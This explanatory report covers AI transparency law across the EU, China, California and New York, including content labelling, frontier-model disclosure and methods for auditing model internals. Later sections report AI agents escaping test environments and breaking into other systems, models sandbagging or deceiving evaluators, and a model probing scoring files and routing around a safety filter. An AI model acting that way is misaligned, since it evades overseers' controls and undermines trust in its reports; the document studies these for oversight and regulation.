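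| The score counts as much as each interviewer's score | Probably not covered | Covered, if it affects the outcome | Probably not covered |

The last row is close to an example in Colorado's draft rules, where the employer owes the rejected applicant a notice. In New York, the same employer could probably skip the bias audit, because the score doesn't outweigh any other criterion. So an employer could end its duty to publish an audit by changing the score's weight in a spreadsheet, without the vendor changing the model. The city would need the employer's records of individual hiring decisions to check whether recruiters apply that weight, and Local Law 144 doesn't require the employer to publish those records.

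## Labels on AI-generated content in China, Europe and California

Hiring rules leave vendors to work out what a useful explanation looks like. Rules on AI-generated content are much more concrete. They require the maker of an image generator to put particular information on the picture or inside the file. These labels provide transparency but not explainability, because viewers can learn from them where a picture came from but not how the model made it.

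According to the University of Turku, the transparency rules of the EU, China and American states have converged most noticeably on labelling, although they differ in scope and execution. An engineer can test how far they have converged by trying to build one file that satisfies all the labelling rules.

### China's two labels

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect on 1 September 2025, along with a national standard, GB 45438-2025, that sets out the labels in detail. This standard is mandatory, whereas the central bank's standard for credit models is only recommended. OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* describes it as the country's first mandatory national standard on AI. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, a newsletter article,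 includes a full translation and says such standards have almost as much authority as law.

The first label is visible. On an image, it must contain "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and a word for "generated" or "synthesised". It must be at an edge or corner, and the text height must be at least 5 per cent of the length of the image's shortest side. A video must show the label from its opening frame for at least two seconds. An audio clip can carry a spoken statement or a short-long-short-short rhythm, which is Morse code for "AI". If users can download or copy the content, the exported file must also carry the visible label.

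The second label is hidden in the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored alongside the picture. It goes in a field whose name includes "AIGC", for AI-generated content.

| Part of the field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Label | 1 if the content is AI-generated, 2 if it may be, 3 if someone suspects it |
| ContentProducer | The name or code of the company that provides the generator |
| ProduceID | That company's unique number for the content |
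| ContentPropagator | The name or code of the platform that distributes it |
| PropagateID | The platform's unique number for the content |
| ReservedCode1 and ReservedCode2 | Optional security information, such as a digital signature |

The field identifies companies rather than users, and has no place for the model's version or the date. Engineers have guidance on where to put it. In August 2025 China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued six practice guides on hidden labels, metadata security and detection, as MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content* (2025) reports. The guide for images covers six file formats and uses XMP, an existing way of storing metadata, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted guidelines on identification methods for AI-generated synthetic image content*.

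According to AGORA's summary, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), platforms must verify, disclose and preserve the labels. If a platform finds a hidden label, it marks the content as AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the uploader declares that AI made the content, the platform marks it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a hidden label nor a declaration but the platform detects signs of AI, it marks the content as suspected AI-generated.

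The third category can affect people who never used AI. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 pictures with no hidden label or declaration, and 500 of them are AI-generated. A fairly accurate detector that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest would label 450 AI pictures and 190 real ones as "suspected". About 30 per cent of the labels would be wrong.

### Article 50 and its code

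Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of an AI system to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format. The organisation using the system must visibly disclose deepfakes, which are images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and falsely appear authentic. It must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it.

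An obviously invented picture of a dragon therefore needs a hidden mark in the EU but no visible label, whereas in China it normally needs both. The EU's visible disclosure requirement also exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

These duties began on 2 August 2026. The amendments to the AI Act gave systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). That grace period has ended. According to FEDIL's *AI Act update*, content published before August does not need to be labelled retroactively, and breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

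The technical detail is in a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission released on 10 June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). For companies that sign, enforcement will focus on whether they follow the code (European Commission, *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, 2026). But the law firm Slaughter and May notes in *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) that signing doesn't guarantee compliance and that a company may comply in some other way.

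Providers that sign generally have to mark content with both digitally signed metadata and a watermark, because no single technique is good enough. A watermark is a pattern in the content itself that software can detect but people can't perceive. GB 45438 makes both a digital signature and a watermark optional.

Providers must also let people check whether content came from their system, usually free of charge. At present, a fact-checker who doesn't know which generator made a picture has to try one provider's tool after another. If 30 tools each had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly attributing a real photograph to their provider's system, and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent.

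IPTC (2026), which maintains metadata standards for the news industry, describes the code's remedy for this. By 2 February 2027, signatories must either adopt a common way to route queries to the right tool or put a readable signpost in the content that shows which tool to use.

### California's hidden record

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and later postponed its effective date to 2 August 2026. The original Act covered generators with more than a million monthly users and required them to offer an optional visible label, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). On 30 September 2026, the state enacted SB 1000, which took effect immediately and removed both the user threshold and the requirement to offer a visible label.

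The Act still requires a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, but not in text. Under the enacted bill, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, the disclosure must give:

- the provider's name
- the name and version of the AI system
- the time and date
- a unique identifier
- whether the system created or altered the content.

The label can contain this information or link to a permanent web page that does. It must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", as far as is technically feasible.

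The provider must offer a free tool that reads these disclosures. Users can upload a file or give a web address, and other software can call the tool automatically. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) notes that a provider may now send users to a suitable third-party tool instead of building one. SB 1000 also renamed the "AI detection tool" a "disclosure verification tool", which is more accurate because an image in which the tool finds no disclosure could be a real photograph, another company's AI image, or the provider's own image after losing its mark.

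The legislature found that consumers lose trust when visible and hidden information about a picture conflict, which is a reason to be wary of visible labels. But the Act doesn't forbid them, so a provider can still add the one China requires.

A companion law, AB 2713, applies from 1 January 2027 to social media, file-sharing, mass messaging and search services with more than two million monthly users. The text published by CalMatters (2026) requires these services to detect information about a file's origin, show users whether it identifies the content as AI-generated, and not knowingly remove it. Makers of cameras and other recording devices have duties from 2028. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty for every day it continues.

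### Where C2PA fits

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open format for recording a file's origin and edits. The software that makes a picture writes the record, signs it with a cryptographic key, and ties it to the file with a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If someone changes the file, the hash no longer matches, but the signature can't stop anyone from deleting the whole record.

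The European code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC concludes that no other technology meets the code's requirement for signed metadata. IPTC's *China and Spain introduce AI-generated content labelling requirements* explains that C2PA has adopted IPTC's field for identifying AI-generated images, so IPTC isn't a neutral judge. Still, anyone proposing an alternative would have to show that it is as tamper-evident as C2PA.

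California's statute doesn't name C2PA either, but it requires a disclosure that works with widely recognised industry standards, which makes C2PA an obvious choice. C2PA metadata alone is easy to remove. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* describes a more durable version that adds a watermark or a fingerprint (a code calculated from the picture's appearance). If the metadata disappears, software can use either one to find a copy stored elsewhere.

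This combination would also fit the European code, which requires both signed metadata and a watermark. The chairs of the group that drafted the code's marking rules say these rules align with California's in a press release from Senator Josh Becker's office, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). Becker wrote SB 1000, so the release is partly promotional, but the two sets of rules do overlap for images, video and audio.

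China is the exception because GB 45438 requires an "AIGC" field, so a picture with a complete C2PA record but no such field doesn't comply. The Chinese field alone doesn't satisfy California's rules either, because it lacks the date and system version they require.

### One picture for all three

Suppose a travel company uses an image generator to make a realistic picture of a real hotel, showing a swimming pool the hotel doesn't have. The picture is 1,600 pixels wide and 1,000 high, and the company wants to publish it in China, Europe and California.

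| | China | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | "AI生成" ("AI-generated") or similar at an edge or corner, at least 50 pixels high | An AI icon or equivalent label, because the picture is a deepfake | Nothing |
| Embedded | The "AIGC" field | A machine-readable mark; under the code, signed metadata and a watermark | The provider, system and version, time and date, identifier, and whether the system created or altered the picture |
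| Detectable | Platforms check the metadata and look for other signs of AI | The provider offers a detection tool | The provider offers a free verification tool; large platforms read the data from January 2027 |

One image file can carry the labels for China, the EU and California. The provider could print "AI生成 / AI-generated" and the EU's icon in a corner, add the watermark, fill in the "AIGC" field, and put the rest in a C2PA record. The same unique number could serve as China's ProduceID and California's identifier. The provider has to add the C2PA signature last, because the file would no longer match the record if the picture or the "AIGC" field changed afterwards.

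The file could lose that match as soon as somebody shares it on a Chinese platform, because the platform adds its own name and number to the "AIGC" field when it distributes the picture. A C2PA checker would then probably report that the file had changed since the provider signed it, even though the pixels were the same. The platform could avoid this by adding a new signed record of its change, but GB 45438 doesn't require one.

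The Chinese field may also disappear in California. AB 2713 only requires large platforms to preserve data that works with "widely adopted specifications" from an established standards body. The Chinese format comes from a standards body, TC260, and every company that labels content in China has to follow it. But the law doesn't define "widely adopted", so an American platform could argue that a format used mainly in one country doesn't qualify.

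Even if the file stays intact, the company may not want Chinese text in the corner of its European and American advertisements. It can make a separate version for China, as long as its software tracks where each copy is going. If a European customer posts the version without the Chinese label on a Chinese platform, the platform will find no "AIGC" field and will have to rely on the customer's declaration or its own detector.

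### What survives upload and editing

The three kinds of mark are lost in different ways. A screenshot of the hotel picture is a new file, so it has neither the "AIGC" field nor the C2PA record, but it still shows the visible label. If the label sits 10 pixels above the bottom edge, cropping the lowest 60 pixels removes the label but only 6 per cent of the picture. The metadata may remain after that crop if the editing software copies it.

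A watermark can survive both edits because it is spread through the picture. The European code requires marks that withstand ordinary processing, such as screenshots, and deliberate attempts to remove them. Slaughter and May note that someone may still succeed in removing a mark. If the unmarked deepfake then spreads on social media, it is unclear how liability would be divided between the platform and the provider. The code only encourages platforms to preserve metadata, whereas China already requires it and California soon will.

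GB 45438 specifies the visible label's height to the nearest per cent but includes no test of whether the hidden label survives an upload. California's statute requires labels to be "extraordinarily difficult to remove", but only as far as is technically feasible, and it sets no test either. Two providers could therefore both call their watermarks durable when one has tested against resizing and the other against a determined attacker.

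Marking and detection technology limits what a stricter rule could achieve. Article 50 calls for marks that are effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, but IPTC thinks no existing solution meets all four criteria. Software that looks for signs of AI in a picture that no longer has any marks is even weaker. The European code makes this software optional for providers because it isn't mature enough, while Chinese platforms depend on similar detection for their "suspected" label.

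Anyone who can download a model may also be able to delete the code that adds the marks. The European code encourages developers to build marking into the model itself, but Article 50 applies only to finished systems. In California, if a provider knows that an identifiable licensee has disabled the disclosure, it has 72 hours to end the licence or send a warning. A licensee that is warned then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. The provider has no duty to look for such changes, so a licensee that disables the disclosure quietly may never be warned.

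## Frontier models: what developers must disclose, and to whom

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The same model can draft a refusal letter, score résumés and write computer code, so its developer rarely knows whom a particular output will affect. Laws on frontier models therefore require the developer to report on the dangers of the model as a whole, and the fullest report usually goes to a government.

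The laws differ in which models they cover. The EU's AI Act has duties for every general-purpose model and extra duties for those with "systemic risk", which it presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and most of its duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. China has no such threshold, and its duties depend on whether the public can use the service.

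### The European documentation form

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025, separate from the code on labelling, gives the details in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. As with the labelling code, signing doesn't guarantee compliance.

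Under the transparency chapter, a developer can fill in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. The form specifies which information is for the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models), national authorities, and companies that build products on the model. The companies receive their information without asking, but the AI Office and national authorities have to request it. The word counts in the table are recommendations.

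| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 20 words | 20 words | 20 words |
| Number of parameters | At least two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Computation used for training | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Training process | 400 words | 400 words | Nothing |
| Reasons for key design choices | 200 words | 200 words | Nothing |
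| How the developer processed the data | 300 words | 300 words | 300 words |

For a model with 73 billion parameters (the internal numbers it learns in training), the AI Office would see the exact figure, while a customer would see "50B–100B". The Act itself is stricter. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists "the architecture and number of parameters" among the things developers must tell customers, but the disclosure form allows a range.

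The form has no field for interpretability or explainability. Its sample answer for architecture is "a transformer architecture", which is true of nearly every large language model.

Suppose the vendor of the résumé tool builds it on a frontier model. The vendor has to help employers interpret a score of 58, but the form gives it almost nothing to work with. The vendor can ask the developer for more information. Under the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), the developer should normally provide, within 14 days, whatever the vendor needs to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to comply with the Act. The developer may still protect its trade secrets, and it can't pass on an explanation of the score that it doesn't have.

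The chapter encourages developers to consider publishing the completed form, but the public has no right to it. The Act separately requires them to publish a summary of the training content.

### The framework and the confidential report

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes two longer documents that developers of models with systemic risk write. Both must cover four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

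The first document is the safety framework, which sets out how the company manages such risks across all its models. It defines tiers of risk, mostly by what a model can do, and describes the safeguards the company would need at each tier. It also gives the company's estimate of when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. The company must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework.

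The second is the Model Report, which covers one model and which the developer normally submits to the AI Office by the time that model goes on the market. In it, the developer mainly argues that the risks are acceptable and states the conditions under which that argument would fail. For example, a developer might argue that its model is safe because it can't carry out a long cyberattack unaided. The developer would then have to add that better tools or further training could change this.

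The report must include the results of every relevant evaluation, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. The samples let officials check what a score means. For example, a low score on a hacking test could mean that the model lacked the skill or that it refused to try. If a scoring fault affected one answer in ten, five random samples would include no affected answers 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵), but the AI Office can ask for more samples.

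Developers must also specify how they intend the model to behave, including the principles it should follow, the topics it should refuse and its system prompt (the instructions it receives before a user types anything). GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* suggests checking for important omissions by comparing this specification with the developer's advertising, framework and evaluations. Testing is still needed to determine whether the model follows the specification.

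*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reviewed more than 40 regulatory documents and concluded that rules on risk assessment specify structure in detail but give too little guidance on how to carry out the assessment. The Code fits that description fairly well. An engineer can use it to write the table of contents of a Model Report, but still has to decide which tests would show that a risk is acceptable.

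Outsiders see much less than the AI Office. Developers publish summaries of the two documents only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive information.

The Code's rules on serious incidents come closest to requiring the kind of explanation a refused borrower receives. A developer has five days to send an initial report after a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, and ten days after a death. The final report, due within 60 days of resolving the incident, must include a root cause analysis that describes the outputs that led to the harm and the factors that contributed to those outputs. The analysis explains particular outputs, but it goes to the authorities, and developers need only provide it to the best of their knowledge. An analysis that traced the harm to a misleading prompt and a failed filter could satisfy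 the rule without explaining what happened inside the model.

### What the Code requires about a model's internals

The safety and security chapter mentions explainability once and never uses the word "interpretability". Several other passages concern the model's internal calculations or its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Some of these passages are more binding than others, even for a developer that has signed.

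| Subject | Operative words | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of risk | "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" | A factor to consider when identifying risks |
| Access for evaluation teams | "model activations, gradients, logits" | A duty, but only "as appropriate" |
| Access for outside evaluators after release | "chains-of-thought" | A duty, "if available" |
| Architecture | "a detailed description" | A duty, when the AI Office asks |
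| Content of the Model Report | chain of thought "less legible by humans" | An example of relevant information |
| Safety measures | "achieving transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning" | An example of an emerging technique |

Activations are the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer. Gradients measure how a result would change if those numbers or the model's parameters changed slightly. Logits are the raw scores the model gives to each possible next word. Researchers need access to these values to study what happens inside a model. But a developer that grants access has not explained how the model reaches its answers, and the Code does not require the Model Report to do so.

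The words "as appropriate" leave developers less discretion than they seem to, because the European Commission's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. Developers must also minimise the chance that a model deceives its evaluators, for instance by deliberately doing badly on a test. If evaluators could detect such deception only from the model's activations, the AI Office would have a good argument that the developer had to provide them.

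The required standard can also rise without any change to the text. Evaluations must be at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines as going beyond accepted practice among developers. If studying a model's internals becomes part of the best available evaluation, signatories will have to do it. How soon that happens depends on how reliable the methods are.

### Enforcement since August 2026

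The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself, order a developer to reduce a risk and have a model withdrawn. It can also impose fines, up to the same maximum as for breaches of the labelling rules, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Office prefers to begin with informal exchanges called "technical compliance dialogues", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

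The AI Office soon went beyond dialogue. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports more than 30 recipients but dates the requests to 1 September.

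OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during the summer. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, did not name the companies but described requests about security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. These questions concern containment and supervision, so a developer could answer them fully without explaining why an agent left its test environment.

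The two cases may also show how far the law reaches. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, and some lawyers argue that its research exemption applies to testing. The Code is broader on this point because signatories promise to assess risks and track serious incidents throughout a model's life, including during development. But the Code is voluntary, so a company that breaks this promise does not necessarily violate the Act.

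### California and New York

California requires developers to disclose more to the public. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. The governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and a California Assembly analysis described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

A large developer must "clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework on its website, according to the official digest on CalMatters. The framework explains how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects the weights (parameters) of unreleased models and governs its own use of those models, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* summarises. With each new model, the developer also publishes a transparency report on intended uses, risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators.

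Developers send two kinds of document to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead. Large developers normally send it a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

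SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, and the model's internal workings aren't among them. A developer could describe interpretability research under risk assessment, but it has no duty to do any. The deception rule gives it a practical reason to do some, since a company that can't tell whether its model is deceiving it may not know that it has an incident to report. However, a developer that doesn't know about an incident might not break the rule by failing to report it, because it can report only the incidents it discovers.

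The company largely writes its own standard, because it chooses the thresholds in its framework and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation if it doesn't follow them. Chinese banks are in a similar position when assessors test their systems against the banks' own design documents. Publication makes a weak framework easier to criticise, although developers may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the law also protects whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to compare a published framework with what the company does.

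New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish a framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will supervise them. As in California, developers don't have to explain a model's internal workings, so the main new engineering task is to build a faster system for identifying and escalating incidents.

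### The federal government

No federal statute requires frontier developers to publish anything comparable, and the Trump administration has tried to limit what states can require. A December 2025 executive order directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and created a task force to challenge them in court, according to the University of Turku. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating the development of AI models. Such a law could displace much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but Congress has not passed one.

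The administration has meanwhile sought access for itself. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this is licensing in practice. That month the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the arrangement, so outsiders couldn't tell whether officials only test a model's behaviour or also examine its internals.

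Several bills would write federal oversight into law. Mills reports that one, introduced by Senators Schatz and Warner on 24 September, would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three other proposals. Representative Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None of these had become law by early December.

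### Filing and testing in China

China regulates a model when it becomes a public service. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing, as recommendation feeds do. The measures do not cover research or internal use that never reaches the public. A Chinese developer could therefore run a very capable model internally without filing it, whereas a large Californian developer would have to report on the risks of such internal use.

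The filing for a generative service contains much more than the short entry in the public registry. The developer submits its security assessment, its service agreement, the rules it gave its data labellers, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Officials can then try the service themselves. Local regulators have taken action against services that didn't file, according to the University of Turku. A trial guideline of April 2026 links filing to a company's ethics review.

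Developers prepare for the assessment with a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is recommended rather than mandatory, but following it is the obvious way to get through the filing. It grew out of a 2024 technical document, TC260-003, which set numerical targets for testing:

| Test in TC260-003 | Minimum sample | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
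| Answers to questions covering 31 risks | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The 31 risks include subverting state power, discrimination, breaches of trade secrets and inaccurate content. The last test requires the model to answer acceptable questions about topics such as China's political system and history, which discourages developers from passing the third test by blocking every sensitive subject.

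These targets are much easier to check than the European requirement to justify that a risk is acceptable, but they are less informative than they look. Some of the 31 risks need only 20 questions in a bank of 2,000, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten questions on each of those risks. A model that failed all ten questions on one risk would lose one percentage point overall and could still pass. The tests also don't show why a model gave an unacceptable answer. A developer can raise the model's score by adding a keyword filter in front of it, without changing or understanding the model.

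Chinese law contains a duty to explain, but the regulator is the one who can invoke it. Under Article 19 of the Interim Measures, a company under inspection must explain the sources, scale and types of its training data, its labelling rules and the mechanisms of its algorithm. The article doesn't specify how deep the explanation of the algorithm must go. If a developer described only how it had trained the model and filtered the answers, the text would give an official little basis for asking what the model had computed. TC260-003 calls for users to be told the limitations of the service and given summary information about the model and algorithm.

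The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which the standards committee TC260 released in September 2025, addresses explainability (可解释性) most directly. It treats poor explainability as a risk inherent in models with complex, opaque internal workings, and encourages developers to keep improving explainability. The framework isn't binding, and it sets no test or deadline for explainability. A developer could meet every numerical target in TC260-003 without making any progress on explainability.

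### What a company can reuse

Google has signed the European code and is large enough for California's rules to apply to it. It first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, before either set of duties existed. That document set out capability thresholds and the company's planned responses, so Google had much of the material for both a European framework and a Californian one.

To meet the Code's transparency chapter, Google had to set up a new contact page, the *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact*, where visitors choose their role before asking for information. The roles match the three audiences of the documentation form. California's transparency reports are public from the start, so developers don't need such a page there.

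METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written as if by an imaginary developer, suggests how much one framework can cover. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, drew mainly on the European code, then on the common features of existing company policies and on SB 53. The shared material includes risk thresholds, outside evaluation, security and the division of responsibility within the company.

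Beyond the framework, the same test results can go into several documents, but each audience needs a different version:

| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable with editing | Risk thresholds, evaluations and safeguards | The same material, in a version fit for publication | Some evaluation results and data records |
| New for this audience | The argument that risks are acceptable, random samples, and plans for the next six months | Regular summaries of risks from internal use | Chinese question sets, keyword lists and labelling rules |
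| Main reader | The AI Office | The public, with some reports to the state | The Cyberspace Administration |

Google doesn't offer its Gemini models to the public in mainland China, so it has no filing there to adapt. A company that served all three markets could use one set of evaluations for Europe and California, but would need a largely separate set for China, where most of the questions test what a model says rather than what it could help someone do. If the company also studied the model's internals, it could include the findings in its European report or its Californian framework, but it wouldn't have to follow a set method or meet a minimum standard in either place.

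## Whether interpretability of a frontier model can be audited

An auditor can't yet certify that a frontier model is interpretable, because nobody can fully explain how one works. An auditor may still be able to check narrower claims, such as whether a model recognises that it is in a safety test, or whether a developer has really removed dangerous knowledge from it. Whether a regulator could sensibly set a standard for evidence about these claims depends on how well the research methods work and whether outsiders can test the results.

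### How researchers study a model's internals

The simplest method is a probe. Engineers collect, say, 1,000 honest answers and 1,000 deceptive ones, record the model's activations for each, and train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart:

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w and b are numbers the classifier learns, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. If the probe works on new examples, the activations contain information that separates the groups. But the model may not use that information, and the probe could be detecting something else, such as length if the honest answers were mostly shorter. Researchers can check for this by testing the probe on long honest answers. They can also push the activations in the direction of w, a technique called steering, and see whether the model becomes more deceptive.

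With a probe, engineers have to choose the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder searches for concepts without such a list. It is a second network that engineers train to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary, by making this quantity as small as possible:

‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Each feature has a fixed pattern dᵢ and a non-negative strength fᵢ. The first term measures how much of the activations the features fail to reproduce, and the second penalises using many features. Suppose the dictionary contains the pattern (1, 1), which appears in text about bridges, and (1, 0), which appears in text about San Francisco. The autoencoder can then write the activations (3, 2) as 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, 0).

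A person or another AI model then labels each feature by reading the passages in which it is strongest. To test a label, researchers can strengthen the feature and see how the model's behavior changes. When Anthropic strengthened a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, it brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts.

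Circuit tracing links features into steps, such as the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" in the earlier state-capital example. Researchers can test this path by suppressing "Texas" and inserting "California". If they have traced it correctly, the answer should change to Sacramento. A successful test supports the explanation of that answer, but the model may reach its answers to other geography questions differently.

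Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for explaining a model's activations in ordinary text. One copy of the model writes an explanation of an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that explanation alone. Engineers train both copies to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. A close match suggests that the explanation contains the right information, but it may also contain false details. One explanation mentioned a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the conversation. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them with other methods.

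The easiest method is to read the model's written reasoning. An auditor can test that reasoning by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the answer but does not appear in the reasoning, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer.

Written reasoning can also omit the model's suspicion that it is being tested. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, Anthropic's autoencoders found signs of this suspicion 16 per cent of the time, although Claude never mentioned it. The figure was 26 per cent on a popular coding benchmark and below 1 per cent in ordinary use. The low rate in ordinary use suggests that the tool doesn't report suspicion indiscriminately, but some of the signs it found in the test and the benchmark could still come from false explanations.

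| Method | What a good result supports | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The activations contain information about a chosen concept | Try different kinds of examples, then steer the model |
| Sparse autoencoder | A feature corresponds to a concept | Strengthen or suppress the feature |
| Circuit tracing | Certain steps contributed to one answer | Replace a step and predict the new answer |
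| Natural language autoencoder | A text contains much of the information in an activation | Rebuild the activation and check the text by other means |
| Written reasoning | The model wrote these steps before answering | Add a hint or change a step and see whether the answer changes |

All these tests need a comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which researchers showed a dead salmon pictures of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues point out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can likewise produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random settings. An auditor could ask a developer to run its method on an untrained copy of the model. If the explanations look equally convincing, those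 of the trained model aren't good evidence of how it works.

### What developers report in system cards

Developers publish their safety test results in documents called system cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes how the company monitored the model's internals during training. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and identified features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and test awareness. It then sampled transcripts and flagged those in which a feature was stronger than in about 99 per cent of a comparison set. Another Claude model grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded harmless ones, such as those where the model was only reading about deception. Staff reviewed the most worrying groups.

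A harmless transcript has about a 1 per cent chance of being flagged as unusual on any one feature. If Anthropic monitored 50 unrelated features, about 40 per cent of harmless transcripts would get at least one flag (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). With so many harmless transcripts flagged, much would depend on the model that sorts them, so an auditor would need to see a sample of what it discarded.

In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched for files on how its work would be scored. In another, a bug left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a feature for guilt and shame was active. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems it found this way. It never used the features directly as a training signal, which avoids teaching the model to hide them.

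Two tools can also suggest different motives for the same action. When a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, the model left a place for the user to add the setting later. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, but a tool that turns activations into text described the model as treating the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked getting round a check and didn't show that the model considered it wrong. An auditor who had only the features might have reported deliberate wrongdoing.

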